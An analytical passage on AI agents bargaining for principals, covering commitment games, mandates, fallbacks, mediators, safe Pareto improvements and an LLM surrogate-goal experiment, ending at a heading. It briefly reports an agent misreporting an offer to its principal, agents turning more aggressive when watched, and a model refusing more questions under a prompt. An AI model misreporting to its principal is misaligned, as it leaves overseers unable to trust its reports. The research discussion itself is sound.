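Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. As Dutta describes their model, each side has a device that binds it to its demand with a fixed probability *q*, and both end up demanding the entire surplus. Suppose the buyer tries to bind itself to taking all $100. If the attempt succeeds, the seller gets nothing whatever it does. If it fails, the seller can get almost $100 instead of $50 by successfully binding itself. Trying therefore raises the seller's expected payoff by 50*q*(1 − *q*), or $12.50 at *q* = 0.5. Both sides try, and at *q* = 0.5 a quarter of the pairs deadlock and each side expects $37.50.

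A small cost of committing makes little difference unless the commitment device is very reliable. At *q* = 0.99, the seller gains only about 50 cents by trying to match a committed buyer, so a $1 fee would be enough to keep the seller flexible, and the buyer would take nearly everything. But if neither side knows which of them will commit, both may do so, and conflict becomes very likely. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that clashing commitments may be unavoidable when the parties can attempt them only before the talks. Principals usually write mandates before the talks.

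Dutta is more optimistic about cases in which the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole surplus, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide. A greedy demand then leaves the other side little to gain from backing down, which makes that side more likely to stand firm. If both sides face the same cost, the greedier one gives in whenever the cost is low enough for either to do so, and in equilibrium they never deadlock. The risk of deadlock also disappears if their costs are independent but tend to be high. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models longer negotiations and finds immediate agreement between familiar bargainers, although other equilibria involve delay.

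Limits enforced in code are probably closer to the bad case, since a payment system either blocks a deal or lets it through. A limit that the agent could relax at a price, for instance by triggering a review that the principal pays for, would be closer to the better case.

### Contracts that the other side cannot see

Principals often steer human agents through pay rather than fixed limits. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that if everyone knows the contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one principal without hurting the other can become the only equilibrium. Suppose the seller's agent earns a fee only if it gets at least $50 of the surplus, and the buyer's agent has the same contract. Then $950 is the only price at which both earn a fee, so neither agent has a reason to hold out for more. Other contracts could fix a 60–40 split. Rigid targets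 that both sides can see can therefore still lead to efficient deals, provided the two principals' targets are compatible.

Most contracts with agents are private, however, and Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that under standard assumptions a secret contract does not work as a commitment. The buyer's agent cannot respond to a floor it doesn't know about, so a secret $960 floor only stops the seller's agent from accepting $940. Katz made an important exception for terms that the principal needs anyway to motivate the agent or share risk. Legal limits may be a similar exception. A supplier can take a federal office's budget limit seriously without seeing the agent's instructions, because the Antideficiency Act is public.

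The principal may also change the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that a commitment has an effect only if it requires something the principal will not want to do when the time comes. If the buyer's agent makes a final offer of $940, the seller will lower the floor, because a gain of $40 is better than nothing. The buyer can foresee this, so the floor has no effect.

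Some commitment can survive renegotiation if one party to the contract cannot see the other side's offers. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's example, a woman may receive a stingy offer worth $1 to her or a generous one worth $3. She has agreed to pay a third person a fee, which is $1 lower if she refuses the offer. Refusing the stingy offer therefore costs her nothing. If that offer arrives, she would like to rewrite the contract, accept the offer, and share the extra dollar with the third person. But the third person suspects that she has received the generous offer and just wants to cut the fee, and so refuses to change the contract.

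Similarly, a principal who relies on an agent's report may refuse to relax a limit because they can't check what the other side offered. Pan and colleagues' example of an agent that misreported an offer suggests that this caution is reasonable. But there is no general rule, and in a second game that Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse, renegotiation removes the commitment completely.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, offer another reply to Katz. The other side often cannot read the contract but can see that it is dealing with an agent. In their example, a proposer splits $6 by offering the responder either $1 or $5 and keeping the rest. A responder who bargains in person accepts the $1, but can instead hire an agent on secret terms. Tough terms pay the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and weak terms pay it for accepting either offer.

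The proposer should make the generous offer if the chance of tough terms is at least 80%, because a low offer then earns at most 20% of $5 on average. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a sensible proposer will be convinced the chance is that high, because nobody would pay for a weak agent to get the same $1 they could get without one.

That inference works poorly for AI agents. People use them to save money and time, so a counterparty learns little about an agent's instructions from seeing that someone sent one. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that the value of delegating depends partly on how likely the other side is to observe it. In the machine sale, this chance may have to be high. Suppose the seller earns $60 if the buyer's agent sees the $960 floor, and nothing otherwise, because the buyer's agent then holds out for $950 and the deal fails. A flexible mandate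 would earn $50, so the floor is more profitable only if the buyer's agent sees it more than five times out of six.

### Mandates that the other side can read

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that a principal often wants an agent that is less desperate to agree than the principal is. A person who hires a human must largely accept the agent's preferences, but an AI agent can in theory be given any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which principals choose preferences that destroy the surplus.

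The same technology could make agents easier to inspect. According to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, computer systems could be much better at showing each other their inner workings and at making conditional commitments. In a well-known example, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) attributes to McAfee, a program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

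A mandate could work the same way:

> Settle at an equal split with any agent that has this same mandate. Demand $60 from every other agent.

If both principals use it, each gets $50. A principal that switches to an unconditional demand for $60 gets nothing, and one that switches to a flexible mandate gets $40, so neither wants to switch. This works only because the agent really would refuse a deal with a stubborn opponent. The two mandates also have to match, so a vendor that writes the same idea in different code could cause a deadlock. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar concern about incompatible implementations, and adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Inspection can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which agents that can simulate each other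 cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but may end up worse off because simulation makes new threats possible.

Showing the code may not convince the other side. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions code that others can't fully inspect and code that its owner changes after the inspection. A principal can likewise replace a signed mandate with a looser one within seconds, whereas Schelling's board could not meet for months. A platform could prevent this by refusing all changes to mandates until the talks end. Schelling imagined institutions of this kind, whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. But such a platform would stop two principals from rescuing a deal that their mandates had ruled out by mistake.

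Reliable visibility prevents deadlock only if one principal can read the other's mandate before writing its own. If both principals write their mandates first and the agents read them later, 4% of pairs still deadlock in the $60 game, even though the agents can leave immediately. If the buyer reads the seller's rigid mandate before writing its own, its best reply is a flexible mandate, which earns it $40, and the agents never deadlock. But writing first is then worth $20 more than writing second, so both principals have a reason to hurry.

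Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this incentive could be disastrous for advanced AI systems that choose actions purely by their consequences. Such systems would have reason to commit early, before they know much about each other. Two of them might each commit to punishing unfair demands, but by slightly different standards of fairness, and end up in a lasting conflict. The loss would be smaller in the machine sale, where a seller who fixes a floor of $960 before learning that the buyer can pay only $950 loses a deal worth $50. An agent that visibly cannot read the other side's mandate has the same advantage as one that commits earlier, as Schelling noticed about negotiators who cannot receive messages.

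One proposal from the discussion of Kokotajlo's post is to make such demands unprofitable. An agent could accept a rigid demand for $60 slightly less than five times in six, so that making the demand earns a little under $50 on average. This policy costs the agent's principal money whenever someone makes the demand anyway, and it deters only those who know about it before they commit.

Experiments with people give some reason to expect fewer deadlocks than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves to a minimum share, and each saw the other's minimum before the proposer made an offer. The theory predicted that responders would claim 10 euros, but both sides tended to commit to about half. By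 the late rounds, these pairs lost almost nothing to disagreement, while pairs that could not commit still lost a significant amount.

Making commitments visible may not be what helped, however. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment. An equal split of 12 euros is also an obvious point to agree on. Two agents have no such point to commit to if they don't know whether their principals would gain $100 from a deal or lose $20.

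## Theory of fallbacks agreed in advance

Principals who can't coordinate their mandates can still agree on what happens if their agents get stuck. Suppose both mandates for the used machine call for a coin toss between $960 and $940 if there is no deal by day *D*. The toss is worth $50 on average to each side, and a gain loses 5% of its value for each day of delay, as in the war of attrition.

### A coin toss on a fixed day

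A flexible agent can accept the other side's price now, for $40, or wait for the coin, which is worth 50e<sup>−0.05*D*</sup> dollars today. Waiting is better if

50e<sup>−0.05*D*</sup> > 40, which means *D* < ln(1.25) / 0.05 ≈ 4.5

So no agent gives in when the toss is less than four and a half days away. If the toss is further away, they fight the usual war of attrition until four and a half days remain, then wait for the toss.

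This is harmless if the toss is immediate and free. The agents never concede, but the principals still get the whole surplus at once. A toss after two days is worth about $45.20 to each side, or $90.50 together. That is still more than the $80 they can expect from the war of attrition, and slightly more than the $87 they would keep with a plain deadline two days away.

The waste occurs when the agents would have settled without the fallback. Suppose the seller's agent is so well known for rigidity that, with no fallback, the buyer's agent would accept $960 on the first morning and nothing would be lost. If a coin toss is available in two days, the buyer's agent waits for it, because the toss is worth $45.20 to the buyer and accepting is worth only $40. The principals together lose $9.50. Fees have the same effect. An immediate procedure that charges each side $8 leaves each with $42 on average,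 so the agents use it every time and the principals together lose $16.

Two flexible agents could avoid the wait by trading at $950 straight away. But proposing $950 is risky if the coin toss chooses between the *last* two offers, as in the clause quoted at the start. If the buyer's agent refuses, the toss is between $950 and $940, and the buyer's expected gain is $55. When less than about two days remain, the buyer does better by refusing, and this risk to the proposer is the simplest form of the chilling effect.

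Fixing the two prices at the outset would remove this reason not to concede, but a coin flip between them also rewards extreme opening offers. A seller whose agent opens at $980 instead of $960 raises its average gain by $10. Final-offer arbitration is meant to remove that reward by having an arbitrator choose the more reasonable offer.

### How the fallback changes the mandates

So far the mandates were given, but principals who know that a deadlock ends in a coin toss have less reason to avoid one. Take again the game in which each principal chooses a flexible or a rigid mandate and the agents can read both. Two rigid agents used to leave with nothing. Now let the fallback give each side *f* dollars, after delay and fees. Principals are willing to choose either mandate if

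60(1 − *p*) + *fp* = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), so *p* = 10 / (50 − *f*)

where *p* is the chance that a principal chooses rigidity. Each side then expects 50 − 10*p* dollars. Once *f* reaches 40, a rigid mandate is at least as good as a flexible one against any opponent, so everyone is rigid and gets *f*.

| Fallback gives each side | Principals who choose rigidity | Pairs that need the fallback | Each side expects |
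|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $20 | 33% | 11% | $46.70 |
| $30 | 50% | 25% | $45 |
| $38 | 83% | 69% | $41.70 |
| $40 | 100% | 100% | $40 |
| $45 | 100% | 100% | $45 |
| $50 | 100% | 100% | $50 |

A fallback that saves $76 of every $100 in a deadlock therefore leaves both principals worse off than no fallback, because it makes deadlocks 17 times as common. To beat the original $48, the fallback has to lose less than $4 of the $100, and a coin toss does so only if it happens within about 19 hours. A fallback worth more than $40 also eliminates the two equilibria in which exactly one side is rigid and no surplus is lost.

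A mediocre fallback is easier to justify when principals would make extreme demands anyway. If principals set rigid mandates to demand $80, each side expects only $32 without a fallback, so the two-day coin toss, worth $45.20, is a clear improvement. In this game, a fallback helps if it pays more than the principals already expect without one. A mediocre fallback may therefore help in a market full of aggressive agents but do harm in one where most agents are reasonable.

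### Mediators, and what they cannot know

A platform could supply a nearly perfect fallback if it knew what a deal was worth to each principal. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, designed something close to this. Each player submits the action it would take on its own, and also decides whether to let the mediator act for it. The mediator works out what would have happened without it. It then looks for the outcome with the highest total payoff for the players who delegated, provided that none of them ends up worse off. (A change that makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off is called a Pareto improvement.)

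Their basic example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator makes both cooperate. With two players, delegating can't leave a player worse off, because nothing changes if the other player stays out, and neither does worse if both delegate. McAleer and colleagues compared this with an older design, in which the mediator uses the players who delegated to punish those who didn't. In a simulated game where two learning agents had to share the work of cleaning a river, the agents always learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing one.

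In the machine sale, the mediator would see that both mandates are rigid and replace the deadlock with a trade. Its rule excludes only results worse than the deadlock, so it would allow both a 90–10 split and an equal one. The principals would therefore have to fix the split in advance. If they chose an equal split, *f* would be 50.

But the mediator has to know that there is a surplus to split. In another simulation, McAleer and colleagues had a mediator assign diners to restaurants using predicted ratings, although the diners' private tastes mattered more. The results were still better than with no mediator, and much better than with a planner who assigned everyone, because diners could refuse the mediator's assignments. The mediator in the machine sale also lacks private information, but its problem is harder because the principals have a reason to mislead it.

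Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade when a buyer and a seller each know only their own reservation value and the bargaining zone may or may not be empty. The result assumes that both sides are free to stay out and that nobody subsidises the procedure.

The difficulty is that the platform would have to subsidize trades to get honest reports from both sides. A seller whose reservation value is $900 gains by claiming $940, as long as the deal still goes through. The platform could remove this incentive by paying the seller whatever the machine is worth to the buyer, and charging the buyer whatever it is worth to the seller. Neither could then gain by lying. But if the machine is worth $900 to the seller and $1,000 to the buyer, the platform would collect $900 and pay out $1,000. It can't recover the loss with an entry fee,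 because sellers and buyers who expect to gain almost nothing would stay away.

How much surplus must be lost depends on the distribution of the two sides' reservation values. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $900 and $1,000. Half of all pairs can then gain from trading, and the average gain over all pairs is $16.67. The best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer values the machine at least $25 more than the seller does. It misses the 44% of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains, so it still captures 27/32, or 84%, of the available gains.

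A simple sealed-bid procedure reaches this optimum. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of $900 asks for $925 and a buyer with a value of $1,000 bids $975, so they trade at $950. A seller with a value of $940 asks for about $952 and a buyer with a value of $960 bids about $948, so they don't trade, even though trading would gain them $20 in total.

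Principals also have reason to misstate the limits in a fallback clause. If the platform set the price halfway between the two sides' fallback limits, a seller with a reservation value of $900 would do better to write $925. Binding arbitration can avoid the theorem by imposing a deal, but then some principals will have to trade at a loss. Signing early is more attractive, because the theorem applies to principals who already know their own values when they decide whether to take part. Two companies that expect to trade hundreds of machines can agree on the procedure before they know the values, when both still expect to gain from it.

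### Improvements that leave bargaining positions alone

Even when everybody knows the surplus, the principals may not both accept a fair coin toss. If each believes the other's agent would eventually give in, each expects close to $60 and won't trade that for a coin toss worth $50. They can't both be right, but each also has a reason to sound confident.

Safe Pareto improvements avoid this argument. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint commitment that leaves every side at least as well off as the original game would have, however that game would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* illustrates the idea with two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could avoid the war by telling their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have.

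But nobody knows those probabilities. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), which builds on their 2022 work, replaces them with two assumptions about how games relate. One is that players never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is worse for them than some other action whatever the others do, so deleting it doesn't change how the game is played. The other is that players treat two games alike if the games have the same structure and each player's payoffs in one are a stretched or shifted version of those in the other. If every outcome of one such game is also better for both players than its counterpart in the other, both should prefer that game, without having to agree on how either would go.

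A token game applies this to real decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), the players write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to take specific actions depending on which moves are revealed. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows payments.

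The main example is a variant of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. Conceding produces the highest combined payoff of any outcome, but the second player never does it because swerving is better for them whatever the first player does.

| First player, second player | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
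|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Dare or swerve, concede | 8, 0 | (not available) |

In the token game, if the papers show that the first player dares and the second swerves, the second player concedes and the first pays it 3, which changes their payoffs from 8 and 0 to 5 and 3. If both swerve, the second player concedes and receives 4, and if only the second dares, it receives 5. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash as in the original game with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

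The token game replaces every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5, so it has the same structure as the original. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares with a probability of 1/6 in either game, but the expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. This works only if the players still do badly when they crash. A token game in which two daring players made peace would have the same flaw as the half-good fallback for rigid mandates, because it would make daring safer without making swerving more rewarding.

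### Why price bargaining needs an outside bettor

The mandate game has no such improvement, even with payments. Three of its four outcomes already split the full $100, as 50–50, 60–40 or 40–60. No payment can make one principal better off without hurting the other, so all three must stay as they are. The only straight-line rule that keeps the seller's payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged also keeps every other payoff unchanged, including the zero for two rigid agents. Improving only that zero gives the game with *f*, which principals play differently.

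To avoid this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling the wasted surplus to an outsider. The two principals create a security that pays $100 if both mandates are rigid and nothing otherwise. If both are rigid, the machine still changes hands, but the principals pass the whole $100 gain to the security's holder. Each principal ends up with zero, as in a deadlock, so neither has a new reason to be rigid or flexible.

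The principals gain by selling the security. Both agents are rigid in 4% of pairs, so a buyer should be willing to pay up to $4 for it. At that price, each principal gets $2 whatever happens, which raises their expected payoffs from $48 to $50. If rigid mandates are set at $80, deadlocks occur in 36% of pairs and the security is worth $36, so each principal gets $18 and again expects $50 in total. Any price above zero leaves both principals better off, so they can sell without agreeing on how likely a deadlock is, which only the buyer has to estimate.

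Unlike buyers of insurance, the principals receive a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the bettor can't influence the negotiation, which would exclude the company that sells the negotiating software. The price must also stay hidden until the end, since each principal would infer from a high price that others expect rigidity. If no bettor is available, two pairs of principals can each promise their wasted surplus to the other pair. A platform with thousands of simultaneous negotiations could arrange this easily if it can determine the size of each surplus.

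To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. The method from 2022, in which principals give their agents altered goals, produced one in 6.4% of the games. Token games without payments did so in 9.0%, and token games with payments in 46.3%, but in most of that last group only one player could benefit. Random payoffs also make the method look more useful for haggling over a price than it is, because every successful deal in a price negotiation has the same maximum total, whereas several outcomes in a random game are unlikely to share exactly the same maximum.

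### Choosing among the improvements

When several improvements are possible, the players have to choose one, and they may disagree. For example, the two principals who sell a security for $4 might each demand $3. This disagreement is smaller than the one over the machine, but if they can't resolve it, they are back in the original game.

Payments make improvements much easier to find but harder to agree on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how far apart the players' preferences were in random games where payments left something to bargain over. A player who accepted the other's favourite improvement got on average only 9% of the most it could have gained. With the altered goals of the 2022 method, the figure was 46%. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise, players got 62% with payments and 82% with altered goals.

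One partial solution is for the agents to renegotiate automatically. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes two AI assistants that must pick a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. The proposed programs first work out what their uncompromising default versions would do. If the defaults clash, each program announces a set of better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one in both sets.

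Under some assumptions about what each side believes, a principal never loses by including enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is the least it would get in any outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Here it is 1, the value of the third slot. The key assumption is that the other side won't become tougher because the principal is willing to include these outcomes.

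That assumption is doubtful in the mandate game. If the only efficient deals are the three in the table, each side's guaranteed minimum is $40, the worst possible value of *f*. Each principal would be right to add the renegotiation clause as long as the other's default stayed the same. But once both expect the clause to operate, neither loses anything by choosing a rigid default, and both may end up with $40 instead of $48. If the agents can trade at any price from $900 to $1,000, the guarantee is worth even less, because one side gets nothing at either end of that range.

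### Surrogate goals

Some negotiators threaten to do damage, and a surrogate goal is meant to make such threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who tells a business owner to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising. The owner instructs an AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 in banknotes as about the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner's business is unharmed.

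This is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, and it works only if the agent reacts to both threats in the same way. If the agent dismisses the threat to burn money, the rival has good reason to go back to the advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two threats alike. Each of their 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each one 20 times, to measure how often they gave in.

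The researchers tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth added fine-tuning of the model that did the translating.

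Fine-tuning matched the responses to the two threats most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for a simple prompt that left no room for reasoning. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored much lower, mainly because it refused more questions.

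The models are old: they included versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. The simple prompt failed on these models but may well work on current ones, which follow complicated instructions much better. Without special instructions, even the stronger models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

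More importantly, the experiment included no threatening agent that could choose how to act. It measured whether the target of a threat behaves consistently, not whether a threatening agent would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it, and switch to the harmless threat. Surrogate goals also do not prevent the two sides from losing surplus when talks fail.

### Can the other side check the commitment?

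A principal who promises to give its agent an altered goal has an incentive to cheat. Suppose two principals agree to settle any deadlock with a coin toss, and to tell their agents to regard the toss as worthless. The agents would then concede as often as before, and the toss would settle only the cases where they still failed to agree. But each principal would gain by secretly telling its agent the truth, since an agent that knows the toss is worth $50 can hold out for it. The other side would see only that the agent refused to concede, which doesn't prove that its principal cheated.

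Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore prefer commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both claim only the disputed part, and one sends its navy while the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Each country may expect to get 5, but no single agreement can give both that much because the best available total is 7.

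In the token version, the countries write "navy" or "announcement" on paper. A lottery over who claims the whole seaway raises the loser's payoff in that case from 0 to 2, while the winner keeps its 5. Everyone can see what the papers said, how the lottery came out, and whether the countries kept their promises, so a country that breaks its promise can be penalized in court or lose reputation. For software agents, a platform could hold the sealed moves and run the lottery, and nobody would need to inspect how the agents make decisions.

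Players may still want to break an agreement even when a breach can be detected. In the Chicken example, when both papers read "dare", the players are supposed to run a 5/12 chance of a crash. Both would prefer to abandon the agreement and swerve, for 3 each. If they expect to do that, daring becomes the better choice whenever the other player might swerve, so both dare and get 3 instead of the expected 3.83 under the token game. The security poses a similar problem, because two rigid principals would rather keep the $100 than hand it to the bettor. But this promise is easier to enforce because the bettor is a third party with a contract and a reason to sue.

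Each of the renegotiating programs has to read the other's code exactly rather than rely on a visible result. This raises the same difficulties as other mandates that agents inspect. Language models add another difficulty, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a contract.

The assumption that players treat games of the same structure alike may fail too. Oesterheld and colleagues put the last of their three steps in a fresh context because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. Similarly, a language model that negotiates firmly over a real machine may play more recklessly, or more kindly, in a token game about that machine just because the instructions call it a game. If so, the improvement is no longer guaranteed, even if both principals keep every promise.

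## Experiments and field records of people bargaining for others

Whether a deadline, a lottery or a call to the principal prevents deadlock depends partly on how agents behave under someone else's limits. Until recently, nearly all such agents were people, who get tired and care what the principal and the other side think of them. They can also quietly exceed their instructions. A lawyer whose client has set a ceiling of $50,000 can agree to $52,000 and persuade the client to accept it afterwards. An AI agent can't do this if a payment system enforces its ceiling, so records of human bargaining probably understate how often a strictly enforced limit blocks a deal.

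### Bargaining through agents in the laboratory

Two people bargaining face to face in a laboratory waste very little of the surplus, but negotiations outside the laboratory often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, attribute this difference to delegation, because real-world negotiations are usually conducted by agents. In their experiment, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between the principals themselves. They relate the result to the theory of commitment and to games in which a principal sends an agent whose preferences differ from its own.

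Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because people also lose deals when they bargain for themselves. On eBay's Best Offer system, a buyer can propose less than the listed price, and the seller can accept, decline or counter. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis examined more than 25 million such listings in 2020. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser note that only about a third of the exchanges in these records end in immediate agreement, though most eBay traders bargain without an agent. Strangers who type offers to each other may do worse than people in the same room, and AI agents are closer to the eBay traders in that respect.

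Hired agents don't always make bargaining harsher. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. Proposals were significantly higher when principals had to hire an agent than when they made the proposals themselves. Several earlier studies had found the opposite. Choy and colleagues think the result depends heavily on how much power the responder has to reject a proposal and how the contract rewards the agent. For example, an agent that earns nothing after a refusal has a reason to offer more of the principal's money.

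According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view is that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the profession rather than the clients. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin proposed in the 1990s that the choice of a lawyer could instead reduce conflict. Two clients who don't trust each other can each hire a lawyer known for cooperating, who would risk that reputation by turning aggressive. A vendor of negotiating software could build the same kind of reputation, but only if the other side can tell which product it is facing and principals can't secretly instruct that product to be difficult.

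### Answering to a constituency

Psychologists have studied representatives since the 1970s as a case of accountability, meaning that a negotiator must justify the result to the people they represent. Klimoski and Ash published an early experiment in 1974. Researchers have usually found since then that accountable negotiators compete harder, presumably because toughness makes them look loyal.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found an exception in 1984, in a paper that called accountability a two-edged sword. Accountability made negotiators more contentious and lowered the joint result when they had no reason to expect a cooperative relationship with the other side afterwards, but it raised the joint result when they did. Negotiators who must get a good deal without antagonising the other side have to look for terms that suit both. On this evidence, pressure from a principal would do more harm in a one-off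 sale of a used machine than in a supply contract that comes up for renewal every year.

Accountability may also lead negotiators to leave some parties out of the deal. In a classroom experiment, *Accountability and Coalitions* (2017) asked groups of three students to form coalitions and made some negotiators answer to a forum of their own. The groups with accountable negotiators performed worse overall. Their members were less willing to include everybody and tended to strike a deal with only part of the group.

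*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) bears directly on timed exits. Participants negotiated either for themselves or for constituents, under high or low time pressure. The payoffs were those of Chicken, where yielding alone is bad but it is worse if neither side yields. The choice between a flexible and a rigid mandate in the machine sale has the same structure. Under high time pressure, people negotiating for themselves became less competitive and reached agreement more often, while representatives became more competitive and ended in impasse more often.

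In the theory of the war of attrition, a nearby deadline saved surplus because both agents gave in at the last moment. This experiment suggests that human representatives may instead refuse to give in then, perhaps because a last-minute concession is the hardest kind to explain to the people they represent. A deadline that leaves the final decision to the agent therefore calls for care. A fallback that starts automatically is less of a concern, since nobody has to give in.

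These effects may not carry over to software, because an AI agent has no job to lose. *Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) compared single negotiators with teams. Single negotiators became competitive when they were accountable, as in earlier work, but team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. The pressure therefore seems to work through a sense of personal responsibility, which nobody has shown a language model to have. But language models learn from human text and may copy the behaviour without the feeling. Pan and colleagues found that AI agents, too, bargained more aggressively when a simulated user was present.

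### A secret reserve price and a telephone

Wholesale used-car auctions in the United States provide much more evidence, and it involves real money. About 15 million cars pass through them each year. The buyers are dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large institutions such as banks, manufacturers and rental companies. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analysed about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010.

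Before the sale, the seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price. If the bidding reaches the reserve, the highest bidder gets the car. If it falls short, that bidder can choose to negotiate, and the auction house contacts the seller, by phone if the seller isn't there. The seller can accept the bid, end the talks or ask for more. If the seller asks for more, the auction house calls the buyer, and it goes back and forth between them until one side accepts or leaves. Two or three hours typically pass between calls.

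The reserve price is the lowest bid the auction house may accept on its own, and it must ask the seller about anything lower. The seller's agent in the machine sale had a similar clause. The table shows how the attempts ended for the 133,523 cars from dealers.

| Where the attempt ended | Cars | Share of all attempts | Share that sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the auction | 14,232 | 10.7% | 89% |
| At the seller's first answer | 99,708 | 74.7% | 77% |
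| After at least one counteroffer | 19,583 | 14.7% | 23% |

Only about 9% of the cars drew a bid that reached the reserve, but 71% of the cars sold. In most of these sales, the seller accepted a bid below the reserve at the first opportunity. In those cases, the reserve averaged $7,132 and the price $6,003, so the sellers took about 16% less than the limit they had set, usually just a few days earlier.

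If the auction houses had treated every reserve as final, the sellers would have lost more than six in seven of their sales. That figure exaggerates the benefit of asking sellers about lower bids, because they would have set lower reserves if they had known those were final. A seller who can still accept a low bid later gives up little by starting with a high reserve. Turning an existing limit into a hard rule in software is therefore risky, because the principal may have meant it as the point at which they wanted to be consulted.

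Buyers walked away at once after about two thirds of the sellers' first counteroffers, and fewer than a quarter of these cars sold in the end. Some of those failures were correct, since sellers tend to ask for more when the bid really is too low. If the bid and the reserve are very far apart, the auctioneer sometimes rejects the bid on an absent seller's behalf, which avoids the calls.

Of the dealers' cars that reached the seller for an answer, 65% sold immediately, about twice the share of eBay exchanges that ended in immediate agreement. This is probably partly because a car buyer has just outbid at least one competitor, which rules out the very low opening offers that anyone can make on eBay.

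### Worthwhile deals that failed anyway

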